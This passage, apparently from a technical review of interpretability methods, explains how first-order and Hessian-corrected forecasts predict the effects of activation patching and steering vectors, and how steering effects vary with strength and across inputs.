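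Still, the method identified the components of known circuits (the parts of a model responsible for a task) better overall than an earlier search based on real patches. A forecast can therefore help researchers decide what to examine first even when the effect sizes it predicts are badly wrong.

Syed and colleagues also point out that the first-order forecast is useless for KL divergence, a common measure of how far one output distribution is from another. KL divergence is zero for the unedited model and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero and so is the forecast for every edit. Anyone who uses KL divergence to forecast the total change in the output distribution therefore needs the Hessian term as the forecast itself rather than as a correction.

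Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified saturated attention as one of two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. If a head pays almost no attention to a position, a tiny change to its query or key makes almost no difference, but a larger change may redirect the head completely. When only one key varies, the attention weight is a sigmoid of that key's score. Raising the score from -6 to 0 then increases the weight by 0.498, but the first-order forecast is an increase of 0.015. Their method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the model.

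The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises a logit by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the forecast puts the indirect effect at -0.99, an error of 10%, the total comes out as 0.01, ten times too small. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the gradient disrupts the cancellation, but taking absolute values discards the sign, so the method can help find components that matter but can't forecast which way the output will move.

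Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with the result of a modified backward pass that treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. They tested it on a task where the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between forecast and measured effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956 with the same number of passes. Correlation does not show whether the forecast sizes are right, though.

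### Where the curvature comes from

Nanda suspected that normalisation, which rescales the residual stream at each layer, caused much of the error in attribution patching. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this on a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to work without normalisation. Attribution patching was no more accurate on that model, so other nonlinear steps must cause most of the error.

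Zhang and Wang asked whether the error arises at the patched component or in the layers after it. They tested an MLP neuron with input $u$ and output $y = \phi(u)$, where $\phi$ is the neuron's activation function. The local curvature is $\phi''(u)$, while the full curvature $d^2f/du^2$ also includes the effects of the later layers. Across three model families, the full curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). A correction based on local curvature alone had an error above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang conclude that the downstream network's response causes most of the error, and that earlier fixes, including AtP\*, fall short because they address only local effects.

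For single neurons, this conclusion is probably too strong. The chain rule splits the full curvature into two parts:

$$\frac{d^2 f}{du^2} = \frac{df}{dy}\,\phi''(u) + \frac{d^2 f}{dy^2}\,\phi'(u)^2$$

In the first part, the local curvature is multiplied by $df/dy$, the slope of the network after the neuron. Comparing the total with $\phi''(u)$ alone leaves out that factor, so a poor match doesn't show that the first part is small. Zhang and Wang's other measurements suggest that the first part can be large. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches to a neuron's input but only 4.3% for patches to its output, and only the activation function separates the two.

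The objection doesn't apply to steering. The residual stream has no activation function at the point where the vector is added, so all the curvature is downstream. The first-order forecast does badly in the residual stream. Patches to the whole residual vector had a median error of 45.4% in Pythia-410M and 42.1% in GPT-2 Small, compared with 4.1% and 5.1% for attention heads.

Attention seems to be an important source of this downstream curvature. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, calculated the largest first-order effect that patching along any single direction could have at a given place in the network. They then trained directions to make the model give the other prompt's answer. At 4,894 places in six small models, at least one trained direction had a larger effect than this supposed maximum, mostly because it changed how much attention later layers paid to the edited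 position. Just before the output, where no attention remains, first-order values were much more accurate. For patches of the whole state there, the median error was between 0.05% and 3.8%, depending on the model. (These figures leave out Gemma-2-9B, which passes its logits through an extra nonlinear function.)

### A score for doubtful forecasts

Zhang and Wang turn the leading error into a reliability score by dividing it by the first-order forecast:

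$$R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}$$

A score of 0.1 means the leading error is a tenth of the forecast. A score near 1 means it is about as large as the forecast, so even the forecast's sign may be wrong. Dividing by the true effect would be more natural, but that would require making the edit.

They also prove how far the score can be from the actual relative error. If $E$ is the true change minus the forecast, then

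$$\left|\frac{|E|}{|g\cdot\delta|} - R\right| \le sR, \qquad s = \frac{L\|\delta\|^3}{3\,|\delta^\top H\delta|}$$

For example, if $R = 0.10$ and $s = 0.2$, the relative error must lie between 8% and 12%. In the sigmoid example, the edit of +1 has a score of 0.38 and an actual relative error of 0.43, while the edit of +4 has a score of 1.52 and an actual relative error of 0.81. The score for +4 correctly indicates a large error, but it is no longer a good estimate of the error's size.

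The difficulty is knowing $L$. Zhang and Wang estimated it by calculating the curvature at the start, middle and end of each patch. The resulting limit on the remainder held for 82% of head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. A correct limit would always hold, so their estimates of $L$ were sometimes too low. Calculating the curvature at the end of the patch also requires running the model with the full patch in place, which already gives the true effect. The theorem explains when the score should be accurate, but a forecaster can't use it to compute a guarantee in advance.

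Whether the score is useful in practice is therefore an empirical question. On 3,600 attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang counted a first-order estimate as bad if its relative error exceeded 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, with a recall of 89% (the share of bad estimates that it caught) and a precision of 36% (the share of flagged estimates that were bad). Per 1,000 components, that comes to roughly:

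| | Bad estimate | Acceptable estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.3 | 144 | 256 | 400 |
| Score of 0.3 or less | 18 | 582 | 600 |
| Total | 162 | 838 | 1,000 |

An estimate with a low score is probably good, since only 3% of the unflagged estimates are bad. A high score raises the chance of a bad estimate from 16% to 36%, which justifies another calculation but not discarding the estimate. These counts depend on which components are in the pool. In a separate analysis with the same threshold, Zhang and Wang report flagging only 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B.

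### Correcting the forecast

The obvious correction is to add the leading error to the forecast:

$$\text{corrected forecast} = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, $H$ has almost 17 million entries, but the calculation doesn't require the full matrix. The software computes $g$, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result with respect to $h$. This produces the vector $H\delta$, known as a Hessian-vector product, whose dot product with $\delta$ gives the term needed. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. But when all components are processed at once, each component's share of the product includes its interactions with the others, which patching it alone would not produce.

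When an edit is too large for one correction, Zhang and Wang divide it into $K$ equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\, g_k\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H_k\,\delta \right]$$

Here $g_k$ and $H_k$ are the gradient and Hessian at $h + \tfrac{k}{K}\delta$. The error bound becomes $L\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$, so doubling the number of steps divides the bound by four. For the sigmoid edit of +4, where the true change is 0.762, one step gives 1.060, two give 0.870 and four give 0.788. Every step after the first requires running the model with part of the edit already in place, so only the one-step version is a forecast from unedited runs.

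Zhang and Wang tested both versions on the name task, a task about years ("The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17"), and factual completions. They divided the average error on the five components with the largest true effects by the range of true effects.

| Model and task | First order | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
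| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

One step reduced the error on 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task tested. It more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on the name task, where the patches, like the sigmoid edit of +4, were too large for a single correction. Five steps brought that error below its original level.

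On factual completions, the correction barely improved forecasts for the largest models, and extra steps made little difference. Too much curvature for one step can't easily explain this. Zhang and Wang also tested integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over points along the edit and converges to the exact effect with enough points. On Gemma-2-2B's factual task, ten points left an error of 40.57%, almost the same as the 40.66% left by the five-step correction, although both methods should approach the true effect. The response may contain jumps too narrow for ten points to catch, or the calculated edit may differ from the one they measured. Until someone finds the reason, a corrected forecast for a factual prompt deserves little more trust than an uncorrected one.

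Individual forecasts can be far off even on GPT-2's name task, where the average results are good. Head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated names and has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised its rank to 12th and the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the true effect. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the threshold would have flagged it.

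On the same task, correcting only the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the work.

### From patches to steering vectors

Nothing in the Taylor expansion depends on where $\delta$ comes from, so the error term, the reliability score and both corrections carry over to steering with $\delta = \alpha v$. The score becomes

$$R(\alpha) = \alpha\,\frac{|v^\top Hv|}{2\,|g\cdot v|}$$

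One Hessian-vector product therefore gives the score at every strength, and a forecaster can solve for the strength at which it reaches a chosen limit. In the sigmoid example the score is 0.38 times $\alpha$ and reaches 0.3 at a strength of about 0.79. The first-order forecast is off by 33% there, close to what the score implies. (At large strengths the remainder takes over, and the score says little about the size of the error.)

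Tanyel and Ayvaz use another result that applies here. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of the edit, $h + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta$, removes the second-order error and leaves only a third-order error. For the sigmoid edit of +1, the forecast is then 0.149, and the true change is 0.150. For the edit of +4, the forecast is 1.000 and the true change is 0.762, so this method is also inaccurate for large edits. It also requires running the model with half the edit applied.

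The error rates in the tables and the 0.3 threshold do not carry over to steering vectors, because patching moves an activation toward a known value and steering does not. A patch of the whole state ends at an activation that the model computed for another text. If the patch covers every position in a layer, the output must be exactly the output for that other text, as Tanyel and Ayvaz prove, so the forecaster knows the result without making the edit. A steering vector may take the activation somewhere that no text would, where the curvature could be quite different.

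Steering also usually changes many positions at once, whereas Zhang and Wang patched one component at a time and forecast one token. When steering adds a vector at every position, $\delta$ has to include all the positions. The Hessian term then contains interactions between positions, which adding up separate corrections for each position would leave out. The expansion holds only while the text stays fixed.

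Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned activations in an early layer toward various directions and measured the change near the end of the network. In six models, small turns had little effect and larger ones had much more. How far they had to turn the activation before the response grew depended on the direction. A gradient taken where the response is still flat will make a vector look weaker than it is at the strength used in practice. It may also rank two vectors wrongly if the response to one starts growing after a smaller turn.

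Zhang and Wang replaced the values of about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features (directions from a learned dictionary) in each of two layers of GPT-2's residual stream. First-order forecasts of the effects had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the measured effects, although such forecasts had been badly wrong for patches to the whole residual vector in the same model. This suggests that the size of an edit matters more than where it is made, so the forecast may work for a weak steering vector and fail for a strong one.

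*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests a linear forecast of steering effects. The forecast assumes that a behaviour responds only to the part of a vector that lies along the usual difference of means. Across 14 directions, forecast and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six combinations of concept and model. But the forecast was too low in two places, and it needed one measured steering effect to set the scale and measured side effects to set the strength of each vector. The results are good evidence that a linear rule can compare related vectors, but weaker evidence that it can predict the effect of a new vector from the unedited model.

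These calculations save work when there are hundreds of candidate vectors, layers or positions to compare. Exact runs on a few of those candidates can help correct the estimates for the rest. For one vector and a few prompts, the calculations don't save work, because a single forward pass with the vector in place gives its true effect on the next token and takes less compute than a Hessian-vector product.

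## Forecasting how the effect changes with steering strength

A slope and its correction describe only small edits, so at the strengths people use in practice, a forecaster needs the shape of the whole curve. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives that shape for a simplified language model and compares it with the behaviour of eleven real ones. In the theory, most tokens, including most of those the vector is meant to promote, become more likely up to some strength and less likely beyond it.

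### A model with no layers after the edit

In the simplified model, each context $c$ (the text so far) has its own freely trainable vector, which a single matrix turns into logits. The model has no attention, MLP or normalisation. Its vocabulary divides into separate concepts, such as lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after contexts of its own concept than after others. The researchers also assume that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

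The steering vector is the usual difference of means, here between $q$ positive contexts, which belong to the target concept, and $q$ negative ones, which do not. Its effect on a token $z$ depends on a single number, which the researchers call the log-odds:

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{positive}} \log p(z\mid c) \;-\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{negative}} \log p(z\mid c)$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.30 after contexts of its own concept and 0.03 after others. If it belongs to the target concept, $M$ is $\log 10$, or 2.3. If it belongs to another concept, $M$ is -1.15 when that concept makes up half of the negative contexts and 0 when it is missing from them. The choice of negative texts therefore helps determine which unrelated words the vector suppresses. In this model, target tokens always have a positive $M$, and all other tokens have an $M$ of zero or less.

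### Why most probabilities rise and then fall

Everything after the edit is linear, so steering adds $\alpha M(z)$ to each token's logit, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. If $p(z)$ is the token's probability before steering, its probability at strength $\alpha$ is

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dp_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\big(M(z) - \bar M_\alpha\big)$$

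where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its own $M$ is above this average and loses probability once the average has passed it. The average itself always rises with $\alpha$, because its slope is the variance of $M$, and it moves from the lowest $M$ in the vocabulary toward the highest. It therefore passes each token in between exactly once, which gives that token a single peak. It never passes the tokens with the highest $M$, so they keep rising, and the tokens with the lowest $M$ keep falling.

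By the same argument, tokens with a lower $M$ peak at lower steering strengths, so off-target tokens peak before target tokens. An off-target token may even peak at a negative strength, in which case positive steering makes it less likely from the start.

For example, take three tokens with logits of -3, 0 and 2 and $M$ values of 2, 1 and 0. The first two belong to the target concept.

| $\alpha$ | Token 1 ($M=2$) | Token 2 ($M=1$) | Token 3 ($M=0$) | Average $M$ |
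|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.118 | 0.876 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.259 | 0.705 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.274 | 0.452 | 0.274 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.001 | 1.95 |

Token 2's probability peaks at $\alpha = 2.5$, where the average $M$ reaches token 2's own value of 1. Token 2 then loses probability to token 1, which had almost none before steering. A first-order forecast made at $\alpha = 0$ misses this change. For a strength of 4, it gives token 2 a probability of 0.531, about twice the true value, and token 1 a probability of 0.050 instead of 0.705.

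### Effects on the concept and on text quality

Adding up the target tokens gives a simpler curve. If $P$ is their total probability, then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\big(\bar M_{\text{target}} - \bar M_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where the two averages cover the target tokens and all other tokens. The difference is always positive, so $P$ always rises, even while some target tokens fall. In the example it goes from 0.124 to 0.726 at a strength of 2.5 and 0.965 at 4. The factor $P(1-P)$ makes the curve roughly S-shaped, with slow growth at both ends.

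If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest $M$, its probability falls to zero at large strengths in both directions. According to the paper's commentary, it returns to its unsteered value, but that contradicts the theorem. The fall to zero is compatible with Park and colleagues' result that steering leaves the odds within an unrelated word pair unchanged, because two words with the same $M$ keep the same relative odds while both become less likely.

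Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, assume a simpler rule, in which the log-odds of a behaviour change linearly with strength:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,\alpha + b + k N^{s}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt, and $a$, $b$, $k$ and $s$ are fitted numbers. For five personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rule's predictions at strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. But fitting the rule requires measuring behaviour at other strengths, and the rule is no longer accurate when the vector is too large.

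In the three-token example, the log-odds of the target rise faster as token 1 becomes dominant, so a straight line is only an approximation. A line through the log-odds at strengths 0 and 1 has $P$ reaching one half at strength 1.81, close to the true 1.75. At strength 4, the line gives $P = 0.914$, while the true value is 0.965. Two quick measurements may therefore be enough to interpolate and to extrapolate a short way.

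The third result concerns cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually come next in a text. It measures how badly the model predicts that text. For small $\alpha$,

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_c(M)\big]$$

where the average runs over contexts. A vector with similar $M$ for all likely tokens does little damage, and halving the strength cuts the damage to a quarter. In the example, the formula gives an increase of 0.016 at a strength of 0.5, and the true value is 0.018. At a strength of 4 it gives 1.00 and the true value is 2.69.

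Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall performance. This assumes perfect training, which removes the term proportional to $\alpha$. In general, the slope of the loss at $\alpha = 0$ is the model's average $M$ minus the average $M$ of the tokens that actually come next. If a set of texts uses the target words more often than the model predicts, a little steering toward those words improves its predictions on those texts.

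### Normalisation and very large strengths

In the simplified model, a large enough strength gives all the probability to the tokens with the highest $M$. A transformer behaves differently because of its normalisation layers. After steering, the vector that reaches the final normalisation is

$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input first, so its output stays within fixed limits no matter how large $\alpha$ is. The term $\alpha v$ has no limit and eventually dominates the other two. The final normalisation then removes its length. In the common version called RMSNorm, it divides a vector by its length and multiplies each of its $d$ numbers by $\sqrt d$ and a learned weight. The logits therefore approach

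$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(v)$$

where $W$ is the unembedding matrix and $\mathrm{LN}$ is the final normalisation. The prompt does not appear in this expression, so at extreme strengths every prompt leads to the same next-token distribution, and the cross-entropy levels off. The logits also stay finite, so the odds between any two tokens level off instead of growing without limit. With RMSNorm, steering in the opposite direction reverses the ranking of the tokens.

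"Large" here means large relative to the activation. If $v$ has unit length and is perpendicular to an activation of length 50, adding it at $\alpha = 50$ gives the result a cosine of 0.71 with $v$. If the activation has a length of 100, the cosine is 0.45. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that these lengths vary much more between prompts in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the activation's own length:

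$$h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Expressing strength as a fraction makes it easier to compare across layers and models, but equal fractions can still have different effects. Fan and colleagues needed strengths about 20 times larger for probe vectors than for difference-of-means vectors on two of their three models, though differences in vector length may explain part of that gap.

Normalisation can also weaken a vector at ordinary strengths. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained for layer 24 performed worse than those for layer 25. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) attributes the difference to the normalisation at the start of layer 25, because a vector inserted just after that step performed as well as those for layer 25.

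In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect approaches its limit in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. As steering strength increased, the log-odds of an answer expressing the target concept against one expressing its opposite changed linearly at first, then curved and flattened. Scaling a weight edit instead of a steering vector gave similar curves. The researchers attribute the flattening to activations leaving the region that the model encountered in training, but normalisation alone would also produce it, so the curves don't show which explanation is right. Their formula fits most curves with an $R^2$ above 0.95, but it has nine adjustable parameters when it covers both steering directions, and they set these after measuring the curve.

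### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested steering vectors for 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and maths, on models ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They built most of the vectors from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that the model had written from an empty prompt.

They also plotted the probabilities of the eight most likely next tokens at $\alpha = 200$. At middle layers, most of these probabilities rose and then fell as $\alpha$ increased, and a few rose throughout, as the theorem predicts. Nearly all of the tokens were related to the target concept, so the plots give little evidence on whether off-target tokens peak earlier. When the vector was added at the last layer, the tokens that finally dominated were generally those with the most extreme $M$. This was generally not the case at middle layers. At early layers,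 the dominant tokens were often unrelated to the concept.

For whole replies, the researchers generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but less regular for Llama 2, early layers, and harder concepts such as lying. Some rose, dipped and rose again. For evil in Gemma-3-1B, the first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of that rise.

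The judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. The top tokens for the lying vector included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", which are words about lying, but repeating them isn't lying. This may explain why *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that trait expression falls again at high strengths, while the theory predicts that the concept's probability keeps rising.

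The cross-entropy results were the most consistent. In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths.

### Which assumptions matter

The assumption of one concept per context is unrealistic, but the single peak doesn't depend on it. The formula for $p_\alpha(z)$ holds whenever the logits change linearly with $\alpha$, and the rest of the peak argument follows from that. The assumption matters for the claim that all target tokens have a higher $M$ than all others. If "cold" is common in texts about evil and also in texts about winter, it may have a high $M$ and peak late even though it isn't a target word.

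The assumption of perfect training matters little for the peaks either, because a forecaster can use the model's own probabilities as $p(z)$. It matters mainly for the claim that steering always does harm.

The simplified model leaves out later layers, and this is the assumption most likely to spoil a forecast. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that later layers shrink an added vector, and that its component along the original direction decays roughly exponentially from layer to layer. A value of $M$ that ignores those layers will therefore be too high at moderate strengths. At extreme strengths the later layers can't cancel the vector, since $R(\alpha)$ is bounded. The simplified model also lacks the flat response to small turns that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found. A forecaster can partly allow for the later layers by replacing $M$ with $Jv$, the first-order change in the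 logits. This gives an estimated peak for every token, but the peak may be at a strength where $J$ has already changed.

### What this allows before the first steered run

For a vector added after the last layer, the forecaster can calculate the next-token probabilities exactly at any steering strength $\alpha$. One unedited run gives $h$, and the logits are $W\,\mathrm{LN}(h+\alpha v)$. For a vector added at an earlier layer, the forecaster can expect most tokens' probabilities to have a single peak as the strength changes, and can use $Jv$ to guess the order of the peaks. Both forecasts are less certain when more layers follow the edit.

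The tokens that dominate at very high steering strengths can be predicted without running the model, because $W\,\mathrm{LN}(v)$ depends only on the vector and the model's weights. If the top tokens are punctuation or unrelated words, the model will output those under strong steering. Reading a vector through the unembedding matrix also seems informative at ordinary strengths. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a score of this kind ranked concepts by how well they could be steered, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

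None of this gives the best strength for a real prompt. The peaks depend on $p(z)$, which changes with the context, and so with each token the model writes. A strength that looks safe for the next token may also ruin a long answer. If each token has a 99% chance of being acceptable, and the chances are independent, a 300-token reply has only about a 5% chance of containing no bad token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most strongly with an acceptable increase in cross-entropy. Both steps involve running the steered model.

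## Forecasting whether a steering vector will work on a given input

Even at a well-chosen strength, a steering vector can work on one prompt and have the opposite effect on another. The pairs of texts used to build the vector give a fair forecast of how often this will happen for a given behaviour. Forecasting which prompts it will happen on is harder, and the best-tested method can do so only after the steered run has started.

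### How often steering backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure steering input by input. Each of their 40 datasets covers one behaviour, such as short-sighted choices or willingness to accept a new goal, and consists of questions with two answers, A and B. To get each vector, they ran the model on every training question twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other, and averaged the differences between the activations at the answer letter. They tested the vectors on new questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

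For one question, let $m(\alpha)$ be the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at steering strength $\alpha$. Tan and colleagues measured $m$ at seven strengths from -1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call the steerability. A positive slope means that steering raises $m$, but not necessarily enough to change which answer the model prefers. For example, if $m$ is -3 without steering and rises by 1 for each unit of $\alpha$, the steerability is 1, but $m$ is still -2 at $\alpha = 1$, so the model still prefers the other answer.

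An input is anti-steerable when its slope is negative. Almost half of the inputs in several datasets were anti-steerable. In datasets that were hard to steer, such as the one on short-sighted choices, the inputs often formed two clusters, sometimes with negative steerability in one of them, and averaging over the dataset hides this split.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar results on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering at strength 1 moved $m$ in the wrong direction from its unsteered value on about a third of inputs, with the share ranging from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst.

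The answer format accounts for some of these failures. Tan and colleagues balanced the training data so that the desired answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No" where those were the options. The vectors still worked better for one letter or word than for the other, and the favored one varied between datasets. Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter doesn't remove it, because the correction changes where $m$ starts, not how fast it rises. The format explained much of the variation between inputs on some datasets, but on others most of it remained unexplained. Free text has no answer letters, so the share of inputs steered the wrong way could be quite different there.

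### Carrying results over to another model or prompt

Behaviours that are hard to steer in one model tend to be hard to steer in another. Across the 40 datasets, steerability in Llama and in Qwen had a Spearman correlation of 0.77. A behaviour's measured steerability in one model is therefore a reasonable guide to its steerability in another.

Tan and colleagues tested transfer between prompts by building vectors under one prompt and using them under another. In some tests the user's message told the model to adopt or avoid the behaviour, and in others it contradicted the system prompt. Steerability before and after the prompt change correlated at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Average steerability was lower after the change, especially in Qwen, and a few vectors did much worse than expected from the correlation.

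A forecaster can try to spot those vectors by comparing the unsteered model's behaviour under the two prompts. Tan and colleagues divided each transferred vector's steerability by that of a vector built under the new prompt. This ratio tended to be lower when the model's unsteered answers differed more between the two prompts, but the correlation was only -0.26 in Llama and -0.46 in Qwen. Even this weak trend is inconvenient, because people usually want to steer a model toward something it doesn't already do.

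### Predicting reliability from the training pairs

The most useful predictors of reliability come from data that the forecaster already has. For training pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the activation with the behaviour minus the activation without it, so that the steering vector $v$ is the average of all the $\Delta_i$. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures how well the pairs agree by their average cosine similarity to the vector:

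$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_i, v)$$

Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement went with larger average effects and fewer wrong-way inputs. Both rank correlations were statistically significant.

The lengths of the differences carry nearly the same information. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the average is shorter than the individual differences. Braun therefore also looked at the ratio

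$$M = \frac{\text{average length of } \Delta_i}{\text{length of } v}$$

which is 1 if all the differences point the same way and larger otherwise. It was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, the average cosine is exactly $1/M$, so these ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

Suppose three quarters of the pairs have the difference (2, 0) and the rest have (-2, 0). The vector is then (1, 0) and $M$ is 2. If new inputs resemble the training pairs, steering will work on average but push a quarter of the inputs the wrong way. Two such groups would also produce the two clusters Tan and colleagues saw.

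The second predictor is how well the vector separates the positive activations from the negative ones. Braun projects both sets onto the line through their means. If the projected positive examples have mean $\mu_+$ and standard deviation $\sigma_+$, and the negative ones $\mu_-$ and $\sigma_-$, the discriminability index is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

If the means are at 1 and -1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the two sets hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1, and with bell-shaped distributions a random positive example lies further along the line than a random negative one only 76% of the time. A higher $d'$ was also associated with larger effects and fewer inputs steered the wrong way. But $d'$ and the average cosine are correlated, so passing both tests is weaker evidence than passing two independent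 ones.

The projection has to be onto the steering vector. When Braun used directions trained to separate the two sets, even hard-to-steer datasets separated almost completely, although their $d'$ was still lower than that of easy-to-steer datasets.

Agreement can also only be compared between vectors built in the same way. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats, some of which put an instruction or worked examples before each question. These additions made the differences agree much more closely. With some formats, ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full set. But no format clearly steered better than the others, and 29% to 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the format. An instruction shared by every pair probably adds the same difference to each, even if that difference has little to do with the behaviour.

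These measures forecast the failure rate for a whole dataset but don't identify which inputs will fail. Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but mostly the same datasets were easy to steer with each vector. Results on individual inputs were much less consistent across formats, and for some pairs of formats they were negatively correlated. Which inputs fail therefore depends on the vector, even when the number of failures hardly changes.

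### When one direction is the wrong model

A constant vector can approximate the difference between the two answers only if that difference has a similar direction and length for every input. Braun found that the directions agreed less on hard datasets than on easy ones, while the lengths varied about as much, relative to their average, on both. Braun concludes that behaviours with low directional agreement need a more flexible edit than a constant vector, for example one that depends on the current activation.

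Low agreement can also come from poor data. Tan and colleagues suggest that some datasets may be too small or too low in quality, or may combine several behaviours that the model represents separately. Testing seven prompt formats doesn't rule this out, because all seven used the same questions. When agreement is low, it makes sense to read the pairs with the lowest cosines before giving up on a single direction. If those pairs share a topic or answer format, two narrower vectors could work better than one broad one.

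A steering vector can also separate positive from negative texts very well but reduce the behaviour when added. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors for the outputs of single attention heads in a study of three models. Unlike the failures above, these reversals held on average across inputs, so subtracting the vector gave the desired effect.

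To find such vectors without generating text, Torop and colleagues steer one head and read the later heads that also separate the two kinds of text well. For a later head with output $r(q)$ on prompt $q$ and its own difference-of-means vector $u$, they calculate

$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\text{average over } q \text{ of } \big(r_\alpha(q) - r(q)\big)\cdot u}{\text{standard deviation over } q \text{ of } r(q)\cdot u}$$

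where $r_\alpha(q)$ is the head's output under steering. If steering at a positive strength makes $\kappa_\alpha$ negative across the later heads, they react as though the concept were absent, and the vector probably needs its sign reversed. Choosing signs this way improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

This test takes little compute, but it runs the edited model, so it is a measurement rather than a forecast. A first-order version would replace $r_\alpha(q) - r(q)$ with a gradient calculation on the unedited model, but its errors could be large, as with any first-order forecast. It's also unclear how often residual-stream vectors have the same problem.

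### Which kinds of behaviour respond

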